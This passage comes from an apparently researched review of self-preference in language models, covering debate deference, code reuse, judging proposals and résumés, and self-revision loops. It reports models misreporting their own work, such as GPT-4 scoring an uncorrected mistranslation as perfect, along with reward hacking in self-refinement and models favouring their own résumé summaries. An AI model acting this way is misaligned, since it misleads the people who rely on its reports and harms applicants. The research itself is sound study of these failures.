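| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3% | 39.2% | +0.307 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.8% | 38.2% | +0.200 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.4% | 48.6% | −0.015 |

This is nearly the opposite of egocentric discounting. When the only options are to keep an answer or switch to the adviser's, the average weight of advice is the share of answers switched. The larger Qwen therefore gave its peer a weight of about 0.8. People give an average adviser about 0.3, though on very different tasks.

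Across four sets of questions, the bias favoured the peer in 18 of 20 cases. Both exceptions were Mistral 7B, which kept 53.5% of its disputed answers in primary-school maths and yielded on 23.3%. Some of the smaller biases may be due to chance. Without labels, a copy can't identify its own answer, so it should yield and keep its answer equally often, apart from chance. The gap between those two rates without labels ranged from −0.157 to +0.111. Eleven of the 20 biases were larger than any of these gaps, and all eleven favoured the peer.

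The labels may not fully explain the deference, however. In the labelled prompt, the agent's own answer always came first and its peer's came last, so an agent that favours whatever it read most recently would look deferential. The prompt also included a request for a new answer based on the "other agents' opinions", which is close to an instruction to listen to them. Shuffling the order while keeping the labels would have shown how much effect the labels had on their own.

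Respect for expertise doesn't seem to be the reason. When Choi and colleagues gave the agents different roles, agents adopted a "doctor's" answer to medical questions 52% of the time and a general "assistant's" 64% of the time. Agents in the two roles were about equally accurate when they answered alone.

### When deference does harm

Hiding the labels hardly changed the accuracy of the debates. Accuracy can stay the same even when the copies change their answers. For example, if one of two copies is right and each adopts the other's answer, one is still right afterwards.

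Deference does more damage when a group starts out mostly wrong. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups that began with a wrong majority unanimously settled on that wrong answer after debating 76% of the time. When the agents reconsidered without communicating, this happened 54% of the time for Qwen and 43% for Llama. But groups that start out mostly right can also end up wrong. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debates among ten copies of a Ministral model with the same agents correcting themselves in isolation. A third of the maths problems were solved only by the isolated agents, and 5.7% only by the debaters. In 56% of the problems that only the debaters got wrong, most of them had been right in the first round.

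Even so, giving in may not be the main reason that debates fail. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 failed debates and attributed 65 to agents reinforcing one another's mistakes, which requires no bias about authorship. In another 17, an agent had the right answer but the final selection missed it. That leaves at most 18 in which a correct agent gave in to the others.

Models can also defer too little to an agent that knows more. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) put four models in a team and told them which member was the expert. Human teams generally match their expert's performance once they know who it is. The models instead negotiated a compromise between expert and non-expert views, and on standard AI benchmarks the teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member. Compromise is a good policy among equals, but it gives an expert too little weight.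 It did make the teams hard to sabotage, because it also limited the influence of a member that set out to mislead them.

### Stubborn or deferential?

In Kumaran and colleagues' study, Gemma showed both faults, sticking to an answer it could see and overreacting to disagreement. Whether a model can see its earlier answer seems to matter a great deal. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the small Qwen3.5-4B gave in to its peers on 8% of questions when its earlier answer was visible and on 89% when it was hidden. This result comes from one model, and Choi and colleagues' agents often yielded even though they could see their earlier answers. But those answers were quoted in a prompt, and a model may hold to a quoted answer less firmly than to one that appears as its own turn in the conversation.

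The kind of question matters too. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) used 50 questions from an international opinion survey, and agents kept their first option in 92% to 97% of comparisons. They rarely switched even when the researchers secretly told another agent to oppose them. The agents may have kept their answers because they would give the same ones if asked afresh, rather than because they were attached to them.

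On questions with a right answer, models more often yield too easily than hold on too firmly, especially when they can't see their earlier answer or when several peers agree on a different one. Most of this evidence comes from small models, and larger ones may yield less easily.

The result is hard to reconcile with Chae and colleagues' label experiment, in which judges gave work lower scores when it was labelled as another model's. The difference in tasks may explain this. A judge is asked to look for weaknesses in another model's work, whereas a debater treats a contrary answer as a correction. *Under the Influence* (2026) found a similar split in agents that received advice on a task. When asked to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, they gave malicious advice an average of −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54. Yet when they weren't asked to rate the advice first, they often followed malicious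 advice despite being able to recognise it as bad.

There is also tentative evidence that labels work mainly by lowering trust in outsiders rather than raising trust in members of the same group. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models faced a majority that was wrong and had no credentials. They gave in more often when the researchers had assigned them the same standing as the majority, but never more often than in the baseline condition. When the majority had credentials, models gave in readily whatever their own standing.

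### Writing code that already exists

Programmers show a version of not-invented-here syndrome when they write a component that a standard library already provides. Coding agents do this too, though not necessarily because of bias.

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 code changes by five commercial agents. Of these, 29.5% imported a library, but only 1.3% added one that the project didn't already depend on. Twist and Zhang think this is lower than human developers' habits would suggest, though they point out that nobody knows the right rate for importing libraries. Many changes are small repairs that need no new library. Agents also often have trouble installing packages, so they may avoid new libraries for that reason.

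The tendency to build seems to be growing. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports how several Claude models responded to requests such as "add caching" in four new projects. (Caching means storing recent results so that a program needn't fetch them again.) Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote its own code instead of using an existing tool in 11% of its choices, compared with 21.4% for the newer Claude Fable 5. For caching, the share rose from zero to 57%. Amplifying has a commercial interest in the question because it sells research to companies that make such tools, but it gave every model the same prompts.

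Fable seems to build its own tools out of convenience rather than contempt for outside work. All 16 of its home-made caches came with a note naming Redis, a widely used product, as the replacement once the project grew. It wrote its own login system in one case because the outside service needed an account that only a person could open. It chose an outside company, Stripe, for all 21 of its payment systems, and Stripe would be much harder than a cache to replace with a few dozen lines of code. Fable's stated reasons may not be the real ones, but its choices fit convenience, since a model that can write a reliable cache in seconds has less reason to depend on someone else's.

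Training probably determines when a model chooses to build something instead of using an existing product. Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose training data ends at the same date, agreed on that choice 95% of the time, though they often chose different products.

The best test compares an agent's use of other people's code with its use of its own. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 75 chains of five programming tasks each. In every task, the agent could reuse functions already in the project and, after the first task, functions it had written earlier. It started each task in a fresh context, with its earlier code still in the files.

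All eight combinations of model and software reused their own functions more often than the project's, by 5 to 19 percentage points. This may not show a preference for their own work, because the instructions listed the agent's earlier functions and encouraged it to reuse them, but didn't name the project's. When Ma and colleagues removed the list for one combination, which ran on Qwen3.7-Plus, it reused 58.9% of the project's relevant functions and only 30.0% of its own.

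Without the list, the agent may not have known which code was its own. Ma and colleagues also tried pasting the full source of its earlier work into the instructions, and the agent still reused just 29.2% of those functions. By the last task, 94.7% of the chains contained a rewritten copy of existing code. We would expect an agent with not-invented-here bias to reuse its own code. Some of the rewriting may have been sensible, because this agent passed all the tests on fewer than a third of its tasks, so its old functions may have been faulty. The simplest explanation, though, is that writing a new function is easier for a model than building on an existing one, whoever wrote it.

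### Machine-written and human-written text

Not-invented-here bias originally described groups, and the relevant group for a model might be language models in general. In *AI AI Bias* (2024), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had models choose between two products or two academic papers, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models consistently tended to choose the one described by a language model. The 2025 version in the journal PNAS added film summaries as a third category. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Systems Often Prefer AI-Written Content, Study Finds*, the models preferred the machine-written descriptions more strongly than human raters did, so better writing alone probably doesn't explain the preference.

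This could be serious for people who submit proposals to an automated reviewer, but a preference for familiar prose would produce the same choices, so it isn't clear evidence of group loyalty.

Experiments that vary the stated source suggest the opposite. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that models gave more weight to answers labelled as coming from human experts than to those labelled as coming from other language models. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but when they saw the past performance of both and had to bet on which would do better, most leaned towards the algorithm.

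## Ranking one's own proposals

If someone rates a proposal and then carries it out, the result shows whether the rating was too high. This test doesn't need a panel to judge the work, and it resembles what an agent does when it chooses which of its ideas to try.

### Circus acts

In a large test on people, Berg (2016), in *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, asked 339 circus professionals (177 creators, 120 managers and 42 people who did both jobs) to forecast how the public would respond to videos of new acts. The Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea* describes the method. Each professional watched ten videos and estimated what percentage of the public would like the act, share the video and go to see the performance. Berg then showed each of 13,248 members of the public one video, which they rated. They could also share it online and give the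 performers part of a small cash bonus.

Creators overestimated how well their own acts would do. But they forecast the success of other people's acts more accurately than the managers did, and the managers did no better than a sample of laypeople. Lee (2016), writing for Stanford's business school, attributes the creators' advantage largely to unusual acts, which managers tended to undervalue even though some were among the biggest hits. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Forecasting the Success of Innovations*, creators with a strong record of success were especially poor judges.

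Creators judged their colleagues' acts well, so poor judgment in general can't explain why they overrated their own. Ownership bias might explain it, but so might the way the acts were chosen. The creators had entered their acts in a contest, and someone with several acts would presumably enter the one they thought best. If their opinions of the acts include some random error, their favourite will usually be one they have overestimated, because an underestimated act is less likely to come first. Similarly, a model might write ten ideas, put forward its favourite and then forecast the result. Its forecast would tend to be too high for the same reason, even if it judged its own ideas just as it judged anyone else's.

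### Designers and their sketches

Engineers often have to choose between ideas long before they can test them. In *The Effects of Gender and Idea Goodness on Ownership Bias*, Toh, Strohmetz and Miller had 110 engineering students spend 20 minutes sketching ideas for a product, such as a milk frother. Two days later, each student reviewed all the unsigned sketches from their team of three or four, including their own, and marked each as worth considering or not.

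Across 2,517 judgments, ownership made no overall difference to which ideas people chose. Men chose 62.8% of their own ideas and 59.6% of their teammates', while women chose 55.9% of their own and 64.3% of their teammates'. Toh, Patel and colleagues had found the same contrast in a smaller study of 37 students, *My Idea Is Best!* (2015).

The students also seemed to favour their own weak ideas and neglect their good ones. Of the ideas that scored poorly with the author's teammates, they chose 53.7% of their own and 44.3% of other people's. Of those that scored well, they chose 76.7% of their own and 98.1% of other people's.

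This pattern may come from how the researchers measured quality. An idea's score depended on how many of its author's teammates voted for it and how confident they were. A student's votes therefore affected the scores of their teammates' ideas but not of their own.

Suppose every student picks 60% of the sketches at random, regardless of who drew them. In a team of four, three teammates vote on each idea, and we can call it good if at least two of them pick it. On average, each teammate will then have picked 78% of the good ideas and 27% of the weak ones, while the students who drew them will have picked 60% of both. Students would appear to protect their own weak ideas even though nobody is biased.

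*Is Ownership Bias Bad?* reports that 45 design professionals also favoured their own ideas only when those ideas had little future value. Their design team judged that value, so this result may have the same problem. Neither result came from building the products to find out whose judgment was right.

### Changes to machine-learning programs

Bansal and colleagues ran every idea that the models in their study proposed. They took eight past machine-learning competitions, with tasks such as identifying dog breeds or predicting taxi fares, and started from a middling solution to each. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each proposed and programmed four changes to that solution, then proposed two further changes to each of the four results. This gave 12 ideas per model and task, or 288 in all. The researchers dropped 19 because a run had failed or a model had returned no usable prediction,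 which left 269.

They asked for half of the ideas to improve the score and half to worsen it, so that the results would include plenty of both. The ideas meant to worsen the score still had to read like serious proposals.

The three models that had written the ideas, plus Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3, then predicted the new score. Each received the task, the current program and its score, the idea and the changes to the code. To compare tasks, Bansal and colleagues expressed every score change in standard deviations (σ) of the actual score changes on that task.

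| Predictor | R² | Slope | Right direction | Share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 36% |

R² is the share of the variation in a model's predictions that the actual results explain. The slope is how much the prediction rises, on average, when the actual change is 1σ larger. The last column is the square root of R². If predictions and results are normally distributed, an agent that runs only the idea it ranks highest would get this share of the best idea's advantage over an average idea.

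Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slopes that all five models underestimate large changes. But an agent choosing what to run has only the predictions, and changes predicted to be large turn out smaller on average. Dividing R² by the slope gives the average actual gain for a predicted gain of 1σ, which is about 0.80σ for Opus 5.5 and 0.62σ for Kimi K3.

The models exaggerated predicted losses as well as gains, so the exaggeration isn't optimism. For ideas that changed nothing, they predicted close to no change on average. Kaddour and colleagues' code reviewers, by contrast, were far too optimistic. Bansal and colleagues' prompt warned that changes sometimes make the score worse, which may have helped prevent such optimism in their models.

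### Comparing an author's forecast with a stranger's

Bansal and colleagues tested for self-preference using residuals, which measure how far a prediction falls above or below the model's own line of best fit. If one of Fable's ideas improves the score by 1σ, Fable's line gives about 0.57σ, so a prediction of 0.70σ has a residual of +0.13σ. The idea may look better than it is, in which case other models will overpredict it too. If their residuals for the same idea average +0.10σ, only the remaining 0.03σ could be due to Fable having written it.

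This remainder averaged 0.01σ across the three writers, with a 95% interval from −0.06σ to +0.08σ. It was no higher than 0.03σ for any of them.

The method slightly understates any bonus a model gives its own ideas, because the bonus also raises that model's line of best fit. If all three writers added the same bonus to their own ideas, which made up about a third of the total, the measured figure would be about five-sixths of the bonus. Correcting for this would move the top of the interval from 0.08σ to roughly 0.10σ. Opus also comes from the same developer as Fable. If the two have similar tastes, using Opus for comparison would hide some of Fable's preference for familiar ideas.

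This is good evidence that the models don't noticeably favour their own ideas when nothing in the context shows which ideas are theirs. They made each prediction in a fresh context, with no authorship label. They had also been told not to predict an idea's effect while writing it, so they had no earlier forecast to defend. An agent that has just argued for an idea, and can still see the argument, is in a different position. In code review, Khullar and colleagues found that a judge in that position was lenient, even though the same judge was accurate in a fresh context.

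Another limitation is that the models wrote some of the ideas to lower the score. A model might favour its sincere proposals but not the ones it expected to fail. The average covers both kinds, so it would show only about half of the bonus given to sincere proposals.

The models were often wrong about which ideas would help. Fable's attempts to improve the score succeeded 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra's 62% and Kimi's 52%. Of the ideas meant to worsen the score, 15% of Fable's and GPT-6 Astra's and 27% of Kimi's improved it instead. In one case, GPT-6 Astra tried to harm a dog-breed classifier by strengthening the penalty that keeps its weights small. Opus predicted that the score would worsen by 1.29σ, but it improved by 1.00σ.

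Kimi's 52% may not reflect overrating, because a model that has to suggest improvements will suggest something even when it rates the chances of success as low. The instructions also required at least one ambitious idea in each batch.

Finally, predicting a score tests only one kind of judgment. In Chae and colleagues' study, labels also had no clear effect on expected effectiveness, but they raised scores for novelty and excitement.

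### Proposals that strangers overrate

In *IdeaScientist*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) looked for self-preference in scores for whole research proposals. Their system wrote proposals with Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, which was also their main judge, so a bias towards its own work could have helped the system beat its rivals.

Liu and colleagues compared Qwen with four other judges. For each judge, they measured how much higher it scored proposals from its own model family than the other judges did, then subtracted its general leniency. For example, if Qwen scored Qwen proposals 4 points higher than the other judges did, and all proposals 3 points higher, its excess self-preference would be 1 point. They describe Qwen's actual excess as negligible and lower than Claude Opus 4.8's.

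The measure may understate Qwen's preference for its own proposals, though, because any bonus Qwen gives them also raises its apparent leniency. Nine of the 29 systems in the main comparison ran on Qwen and only two on Claude. If the judges scored all 29, subtracting that leniency would remove 31% of any bonus Qwen gave its own proposals, but only 7% of any bonus Claude gave its own. There was also no firm standard of quality to check the scores against, because nobody carried out the proposals and the two human experts who scored 50 of them agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.56.

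In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. The researchers chose their topics but not their ideas, and spent an average of 103 hours on the work. Expert reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares these scores with the ones blind reviewers had earlier given the ideas alone, both on a scale from 1 to 10.

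| | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The machine ideas lost between one and two points on every measure. The human ideas lost 0.63 points on the overall score and changed by less than 0.1 on the other three measures. The machine ideas also ended up scoring below the human ones, but with only 43 projects, that reversal could be due to chance.

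Human experts with no stake in these ideas overrated them. The model that wrote the ideas didn't score anything, so this result isn't evidence that models overrate their own ideas. Si and colleagues found that reviewers who could see experiments considered more factors and noticed weaknesses that earlier reviewers had missed. A disappointing result therefore reveals little about the author's judgment unless the author also made a forecast. Even then, a stranger's forecast for the same idea is needed to show whether authorship made any difference.

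Human reviewers may since have become harder to impress. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 11 reviewers assessed proposals by six newer models alongside human papers from 2026. They gave the proposals an average of 50 out of 100 for expected success, and the papers 71. The reviewers didn't know the sources, but they labelled 86% of the proposals and 39% of the papers as machine-written, so they may have scored some work lower because they suspected a machine wrote it.

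### How a small bonus changes the winner

Suppose an agent can test only one of two proposals, its own and a rival's. In a blind comparison, it would give its own 7.1 out of 10 and the rival's 7.2. If it favors its own work by 0.2 points, the size of the label effect that Chae and colleagues found for research proposals, its own proposal rises to 7.3 and wins. If the rival's had scored 8, the bonus would not have changed the choice.

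The table shows how often the winner changes over many such choices if the two authors are equally good and their blind scores follow the same normal distribution.

| Standard deviation of blind scores | Choices that the bonus changes | Choices that the agent's own proposal wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 point | 6% | 56% |
| 0.5 points | 11% | 61% |
| 0.2 points | 26% | 76% |

The effect increases with more proposals, because the best few tend to have similar scores. With five proposals from each author and a standard deviation of 1 point, the agent would pick one of its own about 58% of the time, compared with 56% for a single pair.

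The same calculation applies to the result from Bansal and colleagues. Fable's predictions had a standard deviation of about 0.9σ. With a bonus of 0.08σ, the top of their interval, Fable would rank its own idea above one that was equally good on average 52.5% of the time. But many of the ideas had very similar effects. If the predictions had a standard deviation of only 0.25σ, the same bonus would raise this to 59%. The experiment therefore rules out strong favouritism, but not a bonus that would often decide between nearly equal ideas.

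Such a bonus would do the agent little harm, since it only helps proposals that were already close behind. Poor forecasting is a much bigger problem. An agent that relied on Fable's ranking would miss an estimated 36% of the best idea's advantage even with no favouritism (see the earlier table).

### Résumés

In hiring, the applicant who loses a close decision bears most of the harm. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) used 2,245 résumés written before language models were widely used. They had models of GPT-4o's generation write a new opening summary for each résumé, based on the rest of it. They then showed each model only its own summary and the applicant's, and had it choose the stronger one.

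Xu and colleagues measured bias as the rate at which a model chose its own summary minus the rate at which it chose the other one. After they adjusted for features such as length and tone, the bias of the five larger models ranged from 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o had the highest bias, which means it would choose its own summary 91% of the time. The three models they checked against human raters chose their own summaries even where the raters preferred the applicant's, so better writing doesn't fully explain the bias.

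Most of the bias was probably a preference for machine-written text, because the bias was much weaker when both summaries came from models. After the same adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 15.5 points over Llama 3.3 70B's and by 12 points over GPT-4o's. Llama showed little preference for its own, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's to its own. Before the adjustment, all three judges preferred DeepSeek's summaries. When Xu and colleagues used human raters' choices as the standard of quality, none of the three models showed a statistically significant preference for its own summaries over another model's.

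The researchers also simulated shortlisting by having the judge pick four résumés from a pool of ten. Each pool contained five applicants, entered once with their original summary and once with the judge's own version. Across 24 occupations, the researchers reported an advantage of 23% to 60% for the judge's versions, with the largest gaps in business jobs such as sales and accounting. The pools contained no summaries by other models, so an applicant who used a different model from the employer's might have done nearly as well.

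## Revising one's own drafts

An agent rarely submits the first version of its chosen proposal. It criticises the draft and rewrites it, often several times, and in many systems it also decides when to stop.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known version of this loop. A model writes a draft. The same model, with a different prompt, then writes feedback that should point to a specific weakness and suggest a fix, and rewrites the draft with the feedback and all earlier versions in its context. The feedback and rewriting steps repeat until the feedback identifies nothing to change or the loop reaches a limit, which was four rounds in the paper's experiments. Some later versions also score each draft and keep a revision only if its score is higher.

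A model revising its own draft can leave a bad draft unchanged, make a good one worse, or claim an improvement where there is none. A bias toward its own work might well lead it to overlook faults or praise a revision that is no better, but such a bias is a poor explanation for replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

### How a small scoring error grows

The numbers in this example are invented. A model's first draft deserves 6.0 out of 10, and the model gives it 6.2. In each round, the model writes two revisions of the current draft and keeps the one it scores higher, if that score beats the current draft's.

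| Round | Revision A, true quality | Revision A, self-score | Revision B, true quality | Revision B, self-score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 6.7 | B |
| 2 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 5.9 | 7.0 | B |
| 3 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 7.4 | B |

After three rounds, the self-score has risen from 6.2 to 7.4 while the true quality has fallen from 6.0 to 5.8. The model's overestimate has therefore grown from 0.2 points to 1.6, even though a better revision was available in every round. Perhaps the model favors confident phrasing. It keeps the more confident revision, writes the next two from it, and ends up with an essay phrased far more confidently than its content supports.

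This doesn't require an ownership bias, because a judge with the same taste would make the same choices among a stranger's drafts. It doesn't require consistent taste either, because even if a judge's errors are random, its highest-scoring draft is likely to be one it has overrated, as with the circus creators who entered their favourite acts.

Random errors alone mostly waste effort, though. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulated judges choosing the best of many candidates, and a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with the truth achieved about half the gain of a perfect one. Quality falls only if the judge rewards something harmful or the revisions are worse than the draft on average. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a reliable score can still mislead in every round if it measures the wrong thing. Its proof scores a program on how many tasks it completes within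 a time limit. That score can rise from 0 to 3, for example, while the number of tasks the program would eventually complete falls from 6 to 3.

### Leaving a bad draft alone

Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on seven tasks with three OpenAI models, and results improved by about 20 points on average. The gains were large on tasks where a draft can be better or worse in many ways. In conversation, GPT-4's revised replies beat its first replies 74.6% of the time, though the judge was also GPT-4.

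The loop added at most 0.2 points on primary-school maths. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its answers, but only about 75% of all its answers were right, so at least three-quarters of the wrong ones received no criticism.

Reasoning models recheck their answers without being asked, but they seldom change them. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined what eight models wrote after first reaching an answer to a maths problem. Over 90% of the rechecks confirmed the previous answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The rechecks took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

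Many of those confirmations were correct, so the 90% isn't a failure rate. The share of errors that a model fixes is more informative. On the Chinese picture puzzles in *AhaPro* (2026), Qwen 3.8 Max fixed 23 of its 101 wrong first answers, and Qwen 3.7 Plus fixed 20 of its 203.

Models can often fix a fault once someone points it out. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in fields such as law and mathematics, each with a grading checklist. Over five turns without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. Claude Opus 4.1 went from about 19% to 98.4% when the researchers listed the checklist items its answers had missed. Part of that rise came from the list, since a checklist item can give away some of the answer. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026), a coding agent that was told about a key false claim in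 its reasoning fixed the resulting defect 89% of the time.

The best hint of an ownership bias comes from *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), in which people and models revised answers under the same rules. Both changed others' answers more often than their own, and the difference was much larger for models. An ownership bias would produce this pattern, but so would simple agreement, because a model would probably give its own answer again but may disagree with someone else's.

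A wrong draft can also lower a model's accuracy even if the model didn't write it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models wrong solutions written by strong open models and told them to check each one before solving the problem themselves. On ten hard problems from a 2024 maths competition, GPT-OSS-20B was right 52% of the time with no draft and 17.5% of the time with one wrong draft. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had much smaller drops. Accuracy still fell when the researchers told the models that the draft was wrong. In a number puzzle, attempts made after seeing a wrong draft were closer to it in structure than attempts made without one.

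In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually declined as it repeatedly revised its own solutions, while taking a majority vote over independent attempts raised accuracy. Their other results show that seeing a wrong solution is enough to cause similar errors, whoever wrote it, so stubbornness isn't needed to explain the decline.

### Changing a good one

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, challenged the early optimism about self-correction. They asked models to review their answers and try again without outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on primary-school maths fell from 95.5% to 89.0% over two rounds. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

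Earlier studies had reported gains because their loops used the answer key to stop as soon as the model was right, so it could never change a right answer to a wrong one. With that help, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the common-sense questions. But each question had only five options, so a model that guessed at random among the remaining ones would have reached about 88% after two more tries.

Huang and colleagues also found a problem with one of the *Self-Refine* tasks, in which the model had to write text using a long list of given words. Madaan and colleagues had reported that self-correction raised ChatGPT's score from 44% to 67%, but their feedback prompt explained the task more fully than the first prompt did. With a clearer first prompt, a single attempt scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

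Later work suggests that "cannot" was too strong. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open models revise their answers on three sets of questions. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases on reading questions, but in only 10 of 28 on primary-school maths and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Zhang separates the two effects of revision:

change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × share of those fixed) − (share right at first × share of those spoiled)

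Llama 3.1 8B got only 17.4% of the maths problems right at first. It then fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19.1% of its right ones, which raised its accuracy by about 25.5 points. The larger Llama 3.1 70B also fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers to the reading questions, and it spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. Yet its accuracy fell by 1.1 points, because 89% of its answers had been right at first, so it spoiled more answers than it fixed.

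Revision can raise a model's accuracy even if the model cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), a prompt to reconsider raised accuracy on maths from 32.2% to 40.6%, correcting 50,574 wrong answers but making 23,500 right answers wrong. Those figures imply that the models corrected about 23% of their wrong answers and changed about 23% of their right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy rose only because two-thirds of their first answers were wrong.

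A request to review may suggest that something needs changing. Zhang tried five instructions on the reading questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral instruction lowered it least, while more forceful instructions to switch changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

Tao and colleagues had people and AI models rate the sentiment of film reviews from 1 to 10 and then reconsider their ratings. People's average squared error fell from 2.43 to 2.00, while all five models in the main comparison got worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rose from 1.59 to 2.06. People had more room to improve, but the three best annotators started with about the same error as Claude and still cut it to 1.21. The models revised their ratings more often than people did, and their changes were harmful about as often as they were helpful.

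Newer coding agents spoil good work much less often. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved an agent's patch after every step and later ran the official tests on each version. Claude Haiku 5.5 typically reached a correct patch at step 9 and then worked for another 10 steps. Across the models and test sets they analysed, between 1% and 8% of runs that had reached a correct patch ended with a broken one. After reaching a correct patch, GPT-6 Luna kept it correct in 88% of runs, broke and repaired it in 8%, and submitted a broken one in 4%.

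The agents spent about half or more of the extra steps running tests and other checks, which was reasonable because they couldn't see the official tests and didn't know they had finished. This checking is also hard to reconcile with the idea that an agent overrates its own patch. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found that agents kept editing in 62% of runs after their own tests had first passed. When the researchers asked the same model, or a close relative, to justify each part of the successful patches, the model dropped at least one part from about a quarter of them.

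### Declaring an improvement

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured how far models' scores for their own work differed from its true quality. In the main task, models translated sentences into English from languages such as Yoruba, then listed the errors in their translations and revised them for ten rounds. A perfect translation scored 0, with 1 point deducted for each minor error and 5 for each major error, to a minimum of −25. Bias was the average self-score minus the true score.

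For each of three models, a graduate student marked 50 Yoruba translations from the start of revision and 50 from the end. GPT-4's bias grew from 8.1 points to 14.6 and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, while the translations did not measurably improve.

GPT-4 was asked to translate a sentence about mice that used to have diabetes and no longer did. It wrote that four rats without diabetes had developed it. Over two revisions, it changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", and "added" to "clarified" and then "elaborated", but it didn't correct the mistranslation. GPT-4 raised its own score for the translation from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score went from −11 to −12 and back to −11. When a program that could see a correct translation marked the errors instead, GPT-4 fixed nearly all of them.

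Xu and colleagues call this an amplification of self-bias, but their procedure would have inflated the scores anyway. The loop accepted a revision only if the model scored it higher than the last version, so the self-score could never fall. They also found the same growth without revision. When Llama 2 7B picked its favourite from several of its own translations, its bias rose from 8.75 points with one candidate to 20.9 with 32. Any fallible judge would show some of this growth. To show that authorship mattered, the researchers would also have needed Llama to choose among 32 translations by another model.

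Another of their experiments suggests that models favor a familiar style. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated a separate system's translations, but after paraphrasing them, they overrated the paraphrases, even though the quality had dropped.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that the history of revision affects the judge. The researchers started with 23 college application essays written by people. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 revised each essay five times, using scores and advice from another copy of the same model, which could see earlier rounds. Three people graded every version, and no grader saw two versions of an essay from the same series.

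GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell for the last version. But another copy of GPT-3.5 that saw each essay alone in a fresh context gave scores close to the human ones. The model and the essays were the same in both cases, so neither familiar style nor shared errors can explain the difference. This also counts against Pan and colleagues' suggestion that the author and the judge exploit the same weaknesses because they are the same model.

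The judge with the history had a record of the essay being revised on its own advice. Its judgment may reflect a bias toward that advice, or toward revised work in general. *The revision bias* (Garcia-Rada, John and colleagues, 2019) reports eleven studies in which people preferred things that had been revised, even without any objective improvement. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists a similar bias in models, whose scores can change when they are told that an answer is a refined version. A simple test would be to show the judge the essays in reverse order, or to tell it that someone else had given the advice.

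Neither commitment nor an assumption of progress explains why the gap between GPT-3.5 and the human graders was clear only when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds. GPT-4's scores were inflated, but they didn't move in the opposite direction to the human scores.

The pattern has since appeared in other settings. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a system revised its advice to Japanese rice growers ten times. Crop scientists' average score rose from 3.68 to 4.91 by the third revision and then fell to 2.64. Scores from language models also declined, but by less. Their score for the final version was still higher than for the first, at 5.18 against 4.78, so someone relying on them would have concluded that the ten revisions had helped.

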